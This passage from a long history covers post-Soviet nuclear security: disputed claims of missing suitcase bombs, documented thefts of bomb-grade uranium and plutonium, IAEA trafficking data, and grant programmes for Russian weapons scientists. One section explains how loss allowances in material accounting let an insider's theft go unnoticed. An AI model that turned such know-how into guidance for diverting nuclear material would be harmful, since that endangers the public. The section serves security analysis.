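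The evidence against Lebed is stronger. His figures changed within four months, and he was out of office and building a political career when he gave them. No buyer, smuggler or police force has produced one of the bombs. The general in charge of Russia's warhead custodians said that weapons so small would need costly servicing every few months, so a thief could not simply store one. If warheads last 12 years, as Kataev said, any that went missing before the Soviet collapse would have passed their service life by 2003 at the latest, although the uranium or plutonium inside would still be usable.

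Outside estimates of Russia's stockpile are too imprecise to show whether the hundred bombs that Lebed reported missing were in fact missing. In September 1994 the Pentagon put the Russian total at about 25,000 warheads, while independent estimates a year earlier had been around 32,000. Also in September 1994, John Deutch, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 non-strategic weapons. That range spans 7,000 weapons, 70 times the number Lebed said were missing. The Russian military's serial-number records could show whether any of its warheads are missing, but they might not cover weapons that belonged to the KGB.

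## 1992 onward: thefts of uranium and plutonium

Five months after the Soviet Union dissolved, a chemical engineer named Leonid Smirnov began stealing highly enriched uranium from the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow, carrying it home in his pocket. He had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, which developed small reactors for satellites. This is the earliest confirmed theft of bomb-grade material from the former Soviet nuclear complex, and one of the best documented, because Smirnov later described it in detail.

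### Leonid Smirnov's 1.5 kilograms

Smirnov explained his motive in a 1996 interview for American public television, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong. He had always lived on his pay, but while prices were stable he could plan his purchases up to a year ahead. After the price reforms of 1992 the gap between prices and salaries widened every week, and he panicked. He had no savings and no contacts in trade. Then he read in a newspaper that some people had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He hoped to make $500 at most, about two years' salary, and to spend it on a refrigerator, a gas stove and repairs to his flat.

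He said he had never before taken even a bolt from the plant. A worker at a sweet factory might take sweets, but nobody at Luch thought of stealing uranium, because a thief could not easily sell it.

The theft was easy because Smirnov weighed and recorded the material himself. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he tipped uranium powder into a sample vial that held about 60 grams, wiped the vial clean, checked it with a Geiger counter and put it in his pocket. The gate had no radiation detectors and nobody searched his bag. He emptied the powder into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he took the vial back and put it in with waste that the plant would burn. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts 25 to 30 such thefts, which fits the 1,538 grams that investigators later established. He stopped in September,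 partly because he had passed the 1,200 grams mentioned in the newspaper and partly because he was becoming too anxious.

On Friday 9 October 1992 Smirnov set off for Moscow with the uranium in three lead-wrapped containers. He planned to leave them in a station locker and walk around the city, hinting to foreign and Russian firms about what he had. On the platform at Podolsk he stopped to greet some drunk neighbours, whom the police wanted for stealing batteries from their factory. The police arrested all four men. GAO's 2002 review, *U.S. Assistance to Combat Nuclear Smuggling*, says instead that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both accounts the police were not looking for uranium, and Luch had not noticed that any was missing. In March 1993 a court gave him three years' probation, a lighter sentence than he thought he deserved.

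### How the loss allowance hid the theft

Material accounting should catch a thief like Smirnov. Over a given period, an operator calculates:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the measurement error could reach 200 grams in a month, a plant would need to explain a gap of 400 grams but not one of 50. American plants also looked for trends in these gaps, GAO noted in 1996. A trend could expose a thief who kept each month's gap within the measurement error.

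Luch allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3 percent, to cover spills and residue. Smirnov said that a worker who gathered everything up could take about 1 percent a month without anyone noticing. He took 1,538 grams over three and a half months, about 440 grams a month. If that was 1 percent of what he handled, he handled about 44 kg a month, and the allowed loss was about 1.3 kg, three times what he took. These figures are rough and rest on his memory of the percentages. Other accounts spread the theft over five months, which would lower the amount handled to about 31 kg a month but leave the allowance at three times the theft.

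Suppose that Smirnov's laboratory opened a month with 10 kg, received 44 kg, sent out 43 kg and closed with 9.7 kg. The missing material is 10 + 44 − 43 − 9.7, or 1.3 kg. About 0.9 kg of that went into the drains and the waste, and Smirnov stole the other 0.4 kg and kept it on his balcony. If the plant measured its waste, it would find the 0.9 kg and search for the rest, but it would not discover the theft if it wrote off 3 percent as normal losses.

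The formula also fails if the thief supplies the numbers. Camp suggests that a two-person rule would probably have helped expose or prevent the theft. Evidently nobody was enforcing the Soviet three-person rule in Smirnov's laboratory. Camp also calls the 3 percent allowance unusually high, which seems right. But Camp misreads the 1 percent as the share of the whole facility's material that Smirnov stole. That would put Luch's stock at only about 150 kg, but GAO reports that it had several tonnes.

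Even a tighter loss allowance can hide a large theft at a bigger plant. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) reported on a review by Russia's general prosecutor, whose aide Mytsykov was. At Mayak, a complex in the Urals that recovers plutonium and uranium from used fuel, the normal loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.85 percent. For each tonne of material, that range spans 7.7 kg, almost the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA assumes for a bomb. At Smirnov's pace, by contrast, a thief would have needed nearly five years to collect the 25 kg of HEU that the IAEA assumes for one.

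### The known cases from 1992 to 2001

The table lists the thirteen thefts that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California judged to be confirmed in its *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001). Some details come from GAO and from Potter and Sokova's *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (2002). Percentages give the share of uranium-235.

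| Place and date of discovery | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, October 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU (90%) | Chance arrest |
| Vilnius, May 1993 | 0.1 to 0.15 kg HEU (50%) | Investigation of smuggled beryllium |
| Andreeva Guba, July 1993 | 1.8 kg HEU (36%) | Security officers missed two fuel rods |
| St Petersburg, March 1994 | 3.05 kg HEU (90%) | Arrest of three sellers, according to Russia |
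| Tengen, Germany, May 1994 | 6 g plutonium | Police search on another matter |
| Landshut, Germany, June 1994 | 0.8 g HEU (87.7%) | Police sting |
| Sevmorput, June 1994 | 4.5 kg HEU (20%) | Tip from a co-worker |
| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g plutonium | Police sting |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU (87.7%) | Anonymous tip |
| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg HEU (21%) | Security service sting |
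| Sukhumi, Georgia, December 1997 | about 2 kg HEU (90%) | Inspectors found it gone |
| Bulgarian border, May 1999 | 4 to 10 g HEU (76%) | Customs search of a car |
| Batumi, Georgia, April 2000 | 0.9 kg HEU (30%) | Police, perhaps after a border alarm |

Some of these cases are less certain than the word "confirmed" suggests. The only evidence for the St Petersburg seizure is what Russian officials said about it. Potter and Sokova found no report of a prosecution, and some Russian analysts suspected that the government had invented or altered the case to have something to report to the IAEA. Even in the Podolsk case, the uranium's enrichment is disputed, since an IAEA analyst put it at 45 percent.

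Some lists are longer, such as Potter and Sokova's with eighteen cases and GAO's with twenty, but most of the additional cases involve a few grams or less. In one, a German worker carried rags and a test tube contaminated with less than a milligram of plutonium out of a closed reprocessing plant.

Totals vary even more. The IAEA counts 8.73 kg of HEU and plutonium stolen and recovered between 1993 and 2001, while Potter and Sokova's cases come to more than 42 kg. The IAEA's list leaves out Podolsk, Sukhumi and the two thefts of naval fuel in northern Russia. The higher total includes 18.5 kg that never left its plant. In December 1998 the regional head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that his officers had stopped a group of employees from stealing it from a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk province. He made the announcement two days before the secret services' annual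 holiday, outsiders could find no trial that followed, and some Russian researchers think his office made the story up to impress Moscow. Without this case, Potter and Sokova's total falls to about 24 kg, which is less than the IAEA's figure for a single uranium bomb, and much of that was well below weapons grade.

### Sevmorput: naval officers with no customer

On 27 November 1993 thieves took about 4.5 kg of HEU, in the form of submarine fuel, from a store at the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk. The authorities eventually arrested three men, two of them naval officers. The group had hidden the fuel rods in a garage for several months while looking for a buyer. In June 1994 the brother of one suspect asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities. A court sentenced two of the men to three and a half years each and acquitted the third.

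There was never a real buyer, and the fuel was poor material for a bomb. At 20 percent enrichment, 4.5 kg of uranium contains only 0.9 kg of uranium-235.

Four months earlier, two enlisted men, one of them a guard, had stolen two fuel rods from the naval base at Andreeva Guba, also in the Murmansk region. According to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*, the base was built to repel an attack from outside, and a thief needed only the cooperation of the guard at the alarm post. Security officers caught the two men before the uranium left the area, probably because fuel rods are easier to count than powder. The men implicated two officers, but the court convicted only the enlisted men.

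### Munich: the police as buyers

German police made the largest seizure of plutonium by posing as buyers. On 10 August 1994 they intercepted a suitcase at Munich airport that had arrived on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. It contained 560 grams of mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, including 363 grams of plutonium-239. That is less than 5 percent of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

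The couriers were a Colombian and two Spaniards, and a German court sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years to four years and ten months. The plutonium probably came from the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering at Obninsk, where staff were still counting their fuel discs in 1995. By February 1996 Russian authorities had arrested several accomplices, including a key figure in the theft.

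Many Germans were furious that their intelligence service could help fly plutonium into the country on a passenger plane, and parliament opened an inquiry. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (Ewell 1998) reports that Russian officials repeatedly accused Western agents of creating an artificial market with their stings. The accusation has some force in the Munich case, since the only known buyer was the German state. But someone in Russia still had to get the plutonium out of an institute, and the police did nothing to make that possible.

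### Prague: one leak, several seizures

Four months after Munich, an anonymous caller told the Czech police about a parked car in Prague. The car held 2.7 kg of HEU enriched to 87.7 percent, the largest amount of near-weapons-grade uranium that police outside the former Soviet Union had seized. The people involved included a Tajik, a former worker at a Russian nuclear institute and at least one Czech. They had brought the uranium in by train and hidden it for about six months while they tried to sell it. GAO mentions no buyer. The longest sentence Czech courts imposed was eight or nine years, depending on the account.

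The Prague uranium had the same enrichment as the 0.8 grams that German police had bought in Landshut that June, and Czech police found two more small amounts of it in June 1995. Officials linked all four seizures, and the likely source was again Obninsk. The small lots were apparently samples to show customers. If so, four of the seizures on GAO's list came from a single leak, so the list overstates the number of separate thefts, and a seizure of a gram or less can be a sign of kilograms elsewhere.

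### Sukhumi: the institute that lost its state

The Vekua Physics and Technology Institute was in Sukhumi, in Abkhazia, a region that broke away from Georgia in a war that began in 1992. An inventory from that year recorded up to 2 kg of HEU enriched to 90 percent. The conflict kept outsiders from checking on the uranium until 1997, when inspectors from Russia's atomic energy ministry found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone. An IAEA team also found none in 2001.

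Nobody knows who took the material or whether they had a buyer. Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, said in 2001 that only 655 grams had been there and that it had turned up in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was his own laboratory's share, that the whole institute might have had 2 kg or more, and that someone might have sold it to terrorists or Iraq. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged recovering any of it, and as of 2002 Georgia had not reported the loss to the IAEA.

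Of the thirteen cases, Sukhumi comes closest to a complete breakdown of the state. The thieves in Podolsk and Murmansk were insiders evading a weakened system that still had police, courts and informers, while Sukhumi had no such system left. Sukhumi is also the only case in the table in which the material is still missing.

### What detected thefts can show

Almost all of these cases were discovered by luck or because somebody tried to sell the material. Andreeva Guba and Sukhumi were the only places where anyone noticed a loss before there was a suspect. American and IAEA officials told GAO that police work, rather than border equipment, had led to most of the seizures. Even the one clear success at a border owed little to technology. A Bulgarian customs officer thought a driver looked like a smuggler, found a document about uranium among his papers, turned down a bribe and searched the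 car until he found a vial in a lead container.

This means the known cases are mostly failures, and a thief who already had a buyer would have been much less likely to be caught. Nobody knows what share of thefts the authorities detected. If they detected half, the thirteen known cases would imply another thirteen unknown ones, and if they detected a tenth, there would be 117 more. One border official told GAO that a dedicated nuclear smuggler had a 90 percent chance of getting past his country's controls, though this was presumably a guess.

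The Russian complaint about stings explains only some of the thefts, because just three of the thirteen cases, at Landshut, Munich and Moscow, ended in a sting. Smirnov and the naval thieves stole first and looked for buyers afterwards. But they seem to have believed in a market that barely existed, and Smirnov got the idea from a newspaper.

After the Prague seizure, confirmed cases almost stopped for three years. Ewell's hopeful explanations were that American-funded security upgrades had begun to reach the sites and that officials had become more alert. The gloomy ones were that smugglers had become more skilful, that governments were keeping quiet about what they found, and that Western intelligence services, stung by the Munich affair, had lost interest in looking, with some agents reportedly turning nuclear material away.

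She had no hidden uranium bomb deal to point to, but she did have examples of competent smuggling in other materials:

- At a Mayak factory, the director had his staff falsify customs papers for exports of iridium-192, a radioactive isotope, over at least two years. The scheme came apart when one shipment went through St Petersburg, where the inspectors were more experienced than the local ones.
- In Kazakhstan, police arrested eighteen people over the theft of 146 kg of low-enriched uranium and other metals. A former employee of the Ulba plant had recruited mid-level staff there.
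- In Lithuania, thieves stole a 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina power station in 1992 and buried part of it to sell later. Pieces kept turning up until 1997.

These cases are good evidence that organised insiders could have moved bomb material, but weaker evidence that anyone did, because iridium and low-enriched uranium are less useful to a bomb-maker and easier to sell. A storekeeper at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory took unenriched uranium along with platinum, titanium and nearly 50 kg of tantalum. An official at another major weapons site told GAO's auditors in the mid-1990s that platinum and gold had gone missing there, but no nuclear material. The thieves may have preferred goods they could sell, or the site may have been unable to tell what nuclear material it had lost.

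Russian records do not establish the extent of the thefts. Mytsykov counted about ten criminal cases in four years. In 1999 the head of nuclear accounting at the atomic energy ministry cited 52 thefts of nuclear material, and a year later a deputy minister cited at least 23 attempts. In 2001 a Russian regulator reported a loss of nuclear material in the most serious category, then explained that it was a mismatch between a shipment and its paperwork, which could have been a theft or a clerical error. At Chelyabinsk-70 the investigators could not establish any shortage, because nobody had ever taken an inventory of the store. When soldiers tested the gate at a weapons plant in Arzamas-16, the sentries let through one in every two or three people carrying material out.

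No terrorist group or government is known to have built a bomb from stolen Soviet material. After more than thirty years, this makes it less likely that a capable buyer obtained enough for a bomb in the 1990s, but it does not rule out smaller losses or material that a thief hid and never sold. There is much stronger evidence that the plants were vulnerable to theft. A single employee could remove bomb-grade uranium for months without his employer noticing, and there is no reason to think Smirnov was the only person in the nuclear complex who had unpaid bills and access to such material.

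### Georgia, Moldova and the figures to 2025

Seizures continued after 2001, but less often. In February 2006, Georgian authorities seized 79.5 grams of uranium enriched to 89 percent from a criminal group in Tbilisi, according to ScienceBlog. The IAEA did not hear of the seizure until 2007, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports latest trafficking statistics*.

A 2011 case in Moldova looked more businesslike. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed it from police accounts. Teodor Chetrus, a provincial lawyer, went to a bank to confirm that Ruslan Andropov had deposited more than $330,000 as a first payment. He then collected a bag that the wife of a former Russian officer had brought into the city, and showed Andropov the lead-lined cylinder inside. It was supposed to be the first of several shipments of HEU totaling 10 kg. Police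 arrested Chetrus, but American officials believed that an unidentified black marketeer still had bomb fuel to sell. The full 10 kg, if it existed, would be nearly four times the Prague seizure, but sellers in this trade often exaggerated. In December 2001, for example, Russian police caught a gang near Moscow offering "weapons-grade" uranium that turned out to be reactor fuel enriched to 2.4 percent.

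The IAEA has collected governments' reports of such incidents since 1993 in its Incident and Trafficking Database. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals up to the end of 2025:

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 359 |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 |
| Trafficking or malicious use unlikely | 3,147 |
| Total | 4,626 |

Few of the reported thefts have anything to do with bombs. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry, laboratories and hospitals. Thieves often want the scrap metal. Almost 55 percent of all the thefts happened in transit, as did nearly 70 percent of those in the past decade. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before,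 but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reporting of older cases. Only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

Few confirmed trafficking incidents involved bomb material, and the count depends on definitions. The IAEA counted eighteen incidents with HEU or plutonium from 1993 to 2004. A later IAEA fact sheet (2019) lists only fourteen for the longer period from 1993 to 2018, twelve with HEU and two with plutonium, probably because the agency had changed its categories. In both counts, a few seizures involved kilograms of material and most involved grams.

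Incidents involving nuclear material of any kind have declined since the 1990s, and in 2024 the IAEA described most trafficking as amateur or opportunistic. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that better-organised cases had been rare and that none had occurred for almost a decade. However, the agency can count only the incidents that governments choose to report, and all of those reported in 2025 came from 34 of the 145 participating states.

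## 1992 onward: unpaid weapons scientists and the grants meant to keep them at home

Leonid Smirnov stole uranium because his pay no longer kept up with prices. Soviet weapons designers lost income in the same way, and they could sell what they knew without smuggling anything out. From 1994 the United States, the European Union and Japan paid thousands of them to do civilian research at home.

### Pay and status

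By 1992 a senior Russian scientist earned less than $50 a month, according to Glenn Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). Schweitzer, an American who looked for joint research projects with former weapons institutes, describes a Moscow institute that had worked on missile defence. Its staff fell from more than 10,000 to 2,500, and even the managers went unpaid for three years. It stayed open by renting four floors to Chinese traders, who used them to supply the city's markets with leather jackets and furs.

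State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. De Andreis and Calogero report that in late spring 1993, weapons laboratory staff in Arzamas and Chelyabinsk held protest rallies after two months without pay.

Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, surveyed five of the closed nuclear cities, including the two with design laboratories, and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned under $50 a month, 58 percent of the experts had taken second jobs, and 89 percent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Widener (2001), in *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty*, found that residents relied on their gardens for food because the shops were often bare.

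The missile specialists were somewhat better off. Only 28 percent had second jobs, and 67 percent reported a decline. Yet 25 percent of them wanted to emigrate, while only 14 percent of the nuclear experts wanted to work outside Russia. Poverty alone does not explain who wanted to leave. The missile enterprises were in or near open cities with fewer restrictions, and their staff may have found it easier to imagine living elsewhere.

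More worryingly, 21 percent of the missile specialists said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities saw no moral problem with the choice of employer, saying, "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing".

### Where the scientists went

People who spoke of a Russian "brain drain" often didn't distinguish between scientists who emigrated to the West, those who gave up science, and those who joined foreign weapons programmes. Western governments feared the last outcome, but the great majority of those who left their laboratories gave up science.

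Schweitzer estimated that about a million people worked in Russian research and development in 1998, half as many as ten years earlier. About 500,000 of them were researchers, and he thought only 100,000 of those spent even half their time on real projects. The others kept their positions for companionship, health care and a pension. More than 95 percent of the researchers who looked for a new profession did so inside Russia, many as traders or handymen. Directors at some institutes told American auditors that about half their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, mostly junior scientists, technicians and support workers.

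Emigration was much smaller. After a wave of Jewish specialists left at the start of the 1990s, fewer than 1 percent of the remaining researchers followed. In 1996 another 4,084 were abroad on contracts of more than three months, and Schweitzer expected about half never to return. He guessed that several hundred had gone to countries that worried Western governments, but the Russian statistics grouped those countries under "other". De Andreis and Calogero note that Russian law allowed the state to bar people who knew state secrets from leaving for up to five years after their last contact with those secrets, and to extend the ban case by case.

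Many scientists left the closed cities. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian defence analyst quoted in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), called it fortunate that they had gone to the West. Less is known about where biological weapons scientists went. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 former scientists of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and that nobody knew how many had moved to countries suspected of building such weapons.

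### The science centres

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which Russia later left. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a sister centre in Kyiv. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of the American part of the programme, reports that project funding at the two centres totalled $328.5 million by March 2001. The United States supplied just under half, the European Union about a third and Japan 11 percent. Nearly $50 million of the American share came from the Nunn–Lugar budget through 1996, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997).

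A project began with a proposal from a team at a former weapons institute. The team's own government had to approve it and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. American officials and scientists then checked the proposal for scientific merit, military uses and conflicts with US policy. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also generally wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team. For one board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but had only enough money to fund 31.

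The centres paid scientists through their personal bank accounts after checking the project's financial reports. An institute could take no more than 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day tax-free, while the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Someone on an institute salary of $50 a month could earn a year's pay in thirty days of grant work.

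Few scientists spent most of the year on grant work. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked 50 days or fewer, three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer, and only 207 worked full time. These figures do not fit the original doctrine, which Schweitzer describes as keeping weapons scientists too busy to look for customers abroad. If the grants kept scientists at home, they probably did so by raising incomes and bringing contact with foreign colleagues.

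Nobody knew what share of the weapons scientists the centres reached. Their officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet Union when it collapsed. All the funders together had employed about 21,000, or somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. The State Department thought the share was about half, based on what it called anecdotal evidence. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach some of the scientists it was most meant for.

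Financial cheating seems to have been minor. The most serious case the Kyiv centre had found was a scientist who billed a project for time spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. American auditors examined 17 Moscow projects in 1996 and, in about half the audits, found scientists working more hours than they billed.

The auditors knew much less about what scientists did during the rest of the year. They had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit and could see only the project's records. The contracts did not bar participants from continuing to work for their institutes, including on Russian nuclear weapons.

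### Commercial partnerships and the closed cities

The US Energy Department ran two programs of its own, both meant to replace grants with lasting jobs. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, begun in 1994, first paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories. Later projects required an American company to match the government's contribution and try to sell the result. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, begun in 1998, was meant to create civilian work in the closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It started with Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), Snezhinsk (Chelyabinsk-70) and Zheleznogorsk (Krasnoyarsk-26).

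GAO first audited the commercial scheme in 1999, looking at 15 institutes and 79 projects. It reviewed the Energy Department's work again in 2001 and 2007. The table shows those findings alongside the science centres.

| Scheme | Audit | Money examined | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1999 | $63.5 million | 37% to institutes abroad; the amount reaching scientists is unknown |
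| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 2001 | $15.9 million | 30% spent in Russia |
| Science centres (US programme funds) | 2001 | $133.9 million | mostly pay, sent directly to individuals |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 2007 | $25.1 million in pay on 97 projects | 60% to people claiming weapons experience |

Most of the missing money stayed in the United States, where the American laboratories spent it on salaries, travel, equipment and project overheads. In 1999 GAO could not work out how much of the rest reached scientists, because the institutes deducted overheads and taxes first. After that audit Congress capped the laboratories' share of the commercial scheme's funding at 35 percent, a limit now in *50 USC 2562*.

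Russian officials wanted the closed-city scheme to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs in the ten cities, where about 122,000 people worked in the main nuclear enterprises. After two years it employed about 370 people, mostly part time, GAO found. At that rate it would have needed about 160 years to reach 30,000. About half its projects paid for things such as medical equipment and school exchanges, and were not designed to employ weapons scientists. Energy Department officials said that improving the towns would attract investors, but none of the industry officials GAO asked agreed. The two governments let the agreement behind the scheme expire, and the scheme ended in September 2006.

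The commercial scheme lasted longer but drifted away from the weapons scientists it was meant to support. By 2007 the Energy Department said it had supported 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 lasting private jobs. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 54 percent of the participants had never claimed any weapons experience. It also found that 972 of the participants were born in 1970 or later, too young to have done serious work on Soviet weapons.

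The lists of names and the job counts were unreliable too. The department reviewed 18 people for a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, but the project eventually paid 24, only five of whom were on the original list. One Russian institute supposedly had 350 new jobs, but its officials could account for only 160, mostly part time.

Outsiders could not check a scientist's past. The Russian government refused to hand over résumés, and some American laboratory officials said Russian law forbade them to ask. The programmes therefore relied on what scientists and their directors declared, and both had a reason to say whatever would bring in a grant.

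### The charge of subsidising Russian weapons

Some American critics thought the schemes did harm. *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (1999) argued that American taxpayers were paying people to modernise Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The auditors partly supported this. In 1999 they found that some recipients were still working on weapons of mass destruction, and in 2001 Russian officials told them that most scientists in the closed-city scheme were doing so too. Grants could also sustain institutes that would otherwise have shrunk. By 2007, officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said that the commercial scheme helped them recruit and keep young scientists and stay in operation.

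Congress responded in 1999 by barring the commercial scheme from paying anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. As GAO describes it, the ban did not cover people working on nuclear warheads.

Supporters of the grants could answer that the money was meant to keep scientists away from foreign buyers, and that a designer who still worked for Russia was not working for Iran. A ban on paying active weapons scientists would have excluded many of the people with the most recent knowledge. The State Department also valued the access it gained. Its testimony in *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* says its work with former germ-weapons scientists opened several key civilian sites of the old Soviet programme to American visitors. The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union* urged Congress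 to improve the commercial scheme and keep supporting it.

The size of the grants also limited how much the science centres could have helped Russian weapons development. The $133.9 million in American programme money was spread over 431 institutes, an average of about $310,000 each over seven years. That would pay for heating and some computers, but not for a new warhead. The money was distributed unevenly, however, and projects involving the weapons institutes of Sarov, Snezhinsk or Zheleznogorsk received more than $40 million from the State and Defense Departments.

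Some officials in Moscow complained of the opposite, that Russia was subsidising America. By one estimate that Schweitzer found credible, 8,000 Russian researchers were working on contracts for the Pentagon and the Energy Department in the mid-1990s. The Americans got the results, while the researchers' institutes shared the costs, which came to several hundred million dollars a year.

On balance, the charge that the commercial scheme was a subsidy is convincing for its later years, when Russia's economy had recovered and some institutes were using the money to hire young scientists. A senior official of Russia's atomic agency told GAO that the scheme was no longer relevant. The charge is weaker for the 1990s, when many institutes would otherwise not have paid their staff at all.

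### Evidence that grants made a difference

The designers had little evidence that the programmes worked. GAO told Congress in November 2001 that the effect of aid on a scientist's motives was inherently difficult to assess. Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective.

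Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes on whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. About 21 percent said they would consider it. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to say yes.

Half the sample had received a Western grant. Of these scientists, 12 percent would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of the rest, who included unsuccessful applicants. (The two shares average 18.5 percent, so the overall figure of 21 percent probably uses a slightly different measure.) With roughly 300 people in each group, the 13-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. Ball concluded that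 "the programs work".

Ball's conclusion is stronger than the survey supports. Because the grants were not awarded at random, the scientists who won them may already have had better foreign contacts, more marketable skills or less sympathy for Iran, any of which could have lowered their interest in moving there. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey, and she worked for one of the laboratories in the Energy Department's scheme.

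The sample also left out the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Minatom would not let the researchers into its institutes. Ball and Gerber found that scientists with a background in weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others. This makes it more plausible that the results apply to Minatom's staff, but those staff lived in closed cities under much tighter control. Tikhonov surveyed people in those cities, but the results Carnegie highlighted do not compare people with grants to people without them.

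Scientists who told an interviewer they would work in a country like North Korea would also not necessarily have moved there. Schweitzer counted about 20,000 people in the nuclear complex whose skills might interest a hostile state. If 21 percent of them had left to work for one, about 4,200 people would have gone, and no departure on that scale has come to light.

The evidence on grants to ordinary scientists is better designed than the evidence on grants to weapons scientists. Shortly after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded emergency grants of $500 to more than 28,000 ordinary scientists. For someone earning $50 a month, that was ten months' income. Eligibility depended on a scientist's publications, so in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) the economist Ina Ganguli could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who were alike in most other ways.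 She found that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to remain in science.

Schweitzer had guessed that grants probably did not decide whether most researchers stayed in science. Ganguli's comparison is better evidence than his impression, at least for scientists near the cutoff. But she measured whether people stayed in research, and someone who stays in research can still sell their skills abroad. Her result supports the first step of the argument for the science centres, that small sums could change careers in the early 1990s, but it does not test whether the grants kept scientists from selling weapons skills.

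### Offers from abroad

Foreign recruiters tried to hire former Soviet weapons scientists. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company, Sun Shine Industrial, that offered customers access to "detailed files of hundreds of former Soviet Union experts" in rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had accepted. Physicists at several Moscow institutes, who were ready to repair video recorders to get by, said they had turned down approaches from Middle Eastern countries.

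Sometimes scientists approached foreign governments themselves. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the germ-weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. He reportedly got no response.

In 1992 a large group of specialists from Miass, a missile-building city in the Urals, boarded a plane in Moscow for Pyongyang, but the Russian authorities took them off at the last minute. Some of them may already have visited North Korea to look at the living conditions. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, in their introduction to Tikhonov's survey, call this the only known attempt at mass recruitment. As of 2001 they had no concrete evidence that other specialists had emigrated to countries like North Korea, even individually.

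As with the stolen uranium, a successful attempt would have been less likely to come to light than a failed one. The Miass group had to fly a whole team out through an airport that the state still controlled. A single retired engineer could travel as a tourist, or stay at home and fax drawings, as Pikayev and Wolfsthal pointed out.

The evidence on Iran's recruitment of biologists is especially uncertain. In 1998 two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former germ-weapons institutes near Moscow and heard of salary offers of $5,000 a month, about a hundred times what a senior scientist had earned in 1992. One microbiologist said the Iranians had bluntly asked him to go back to making biological weapons. Two people knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran, but nobody could say what they had done there. Schweitzer's Iranian acquaintances told him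 that the US government was paranoid.

Schweitzer thought knowledge was most likely to leak during short trips that Russian officials had approved. The security services might also reclassify a secret if officials in Moscow thought the price was high enough. Grants to individual scientists could not prevent that kind of transfer, because the state itself would be selling the knowledge.

### What one recruit can bring

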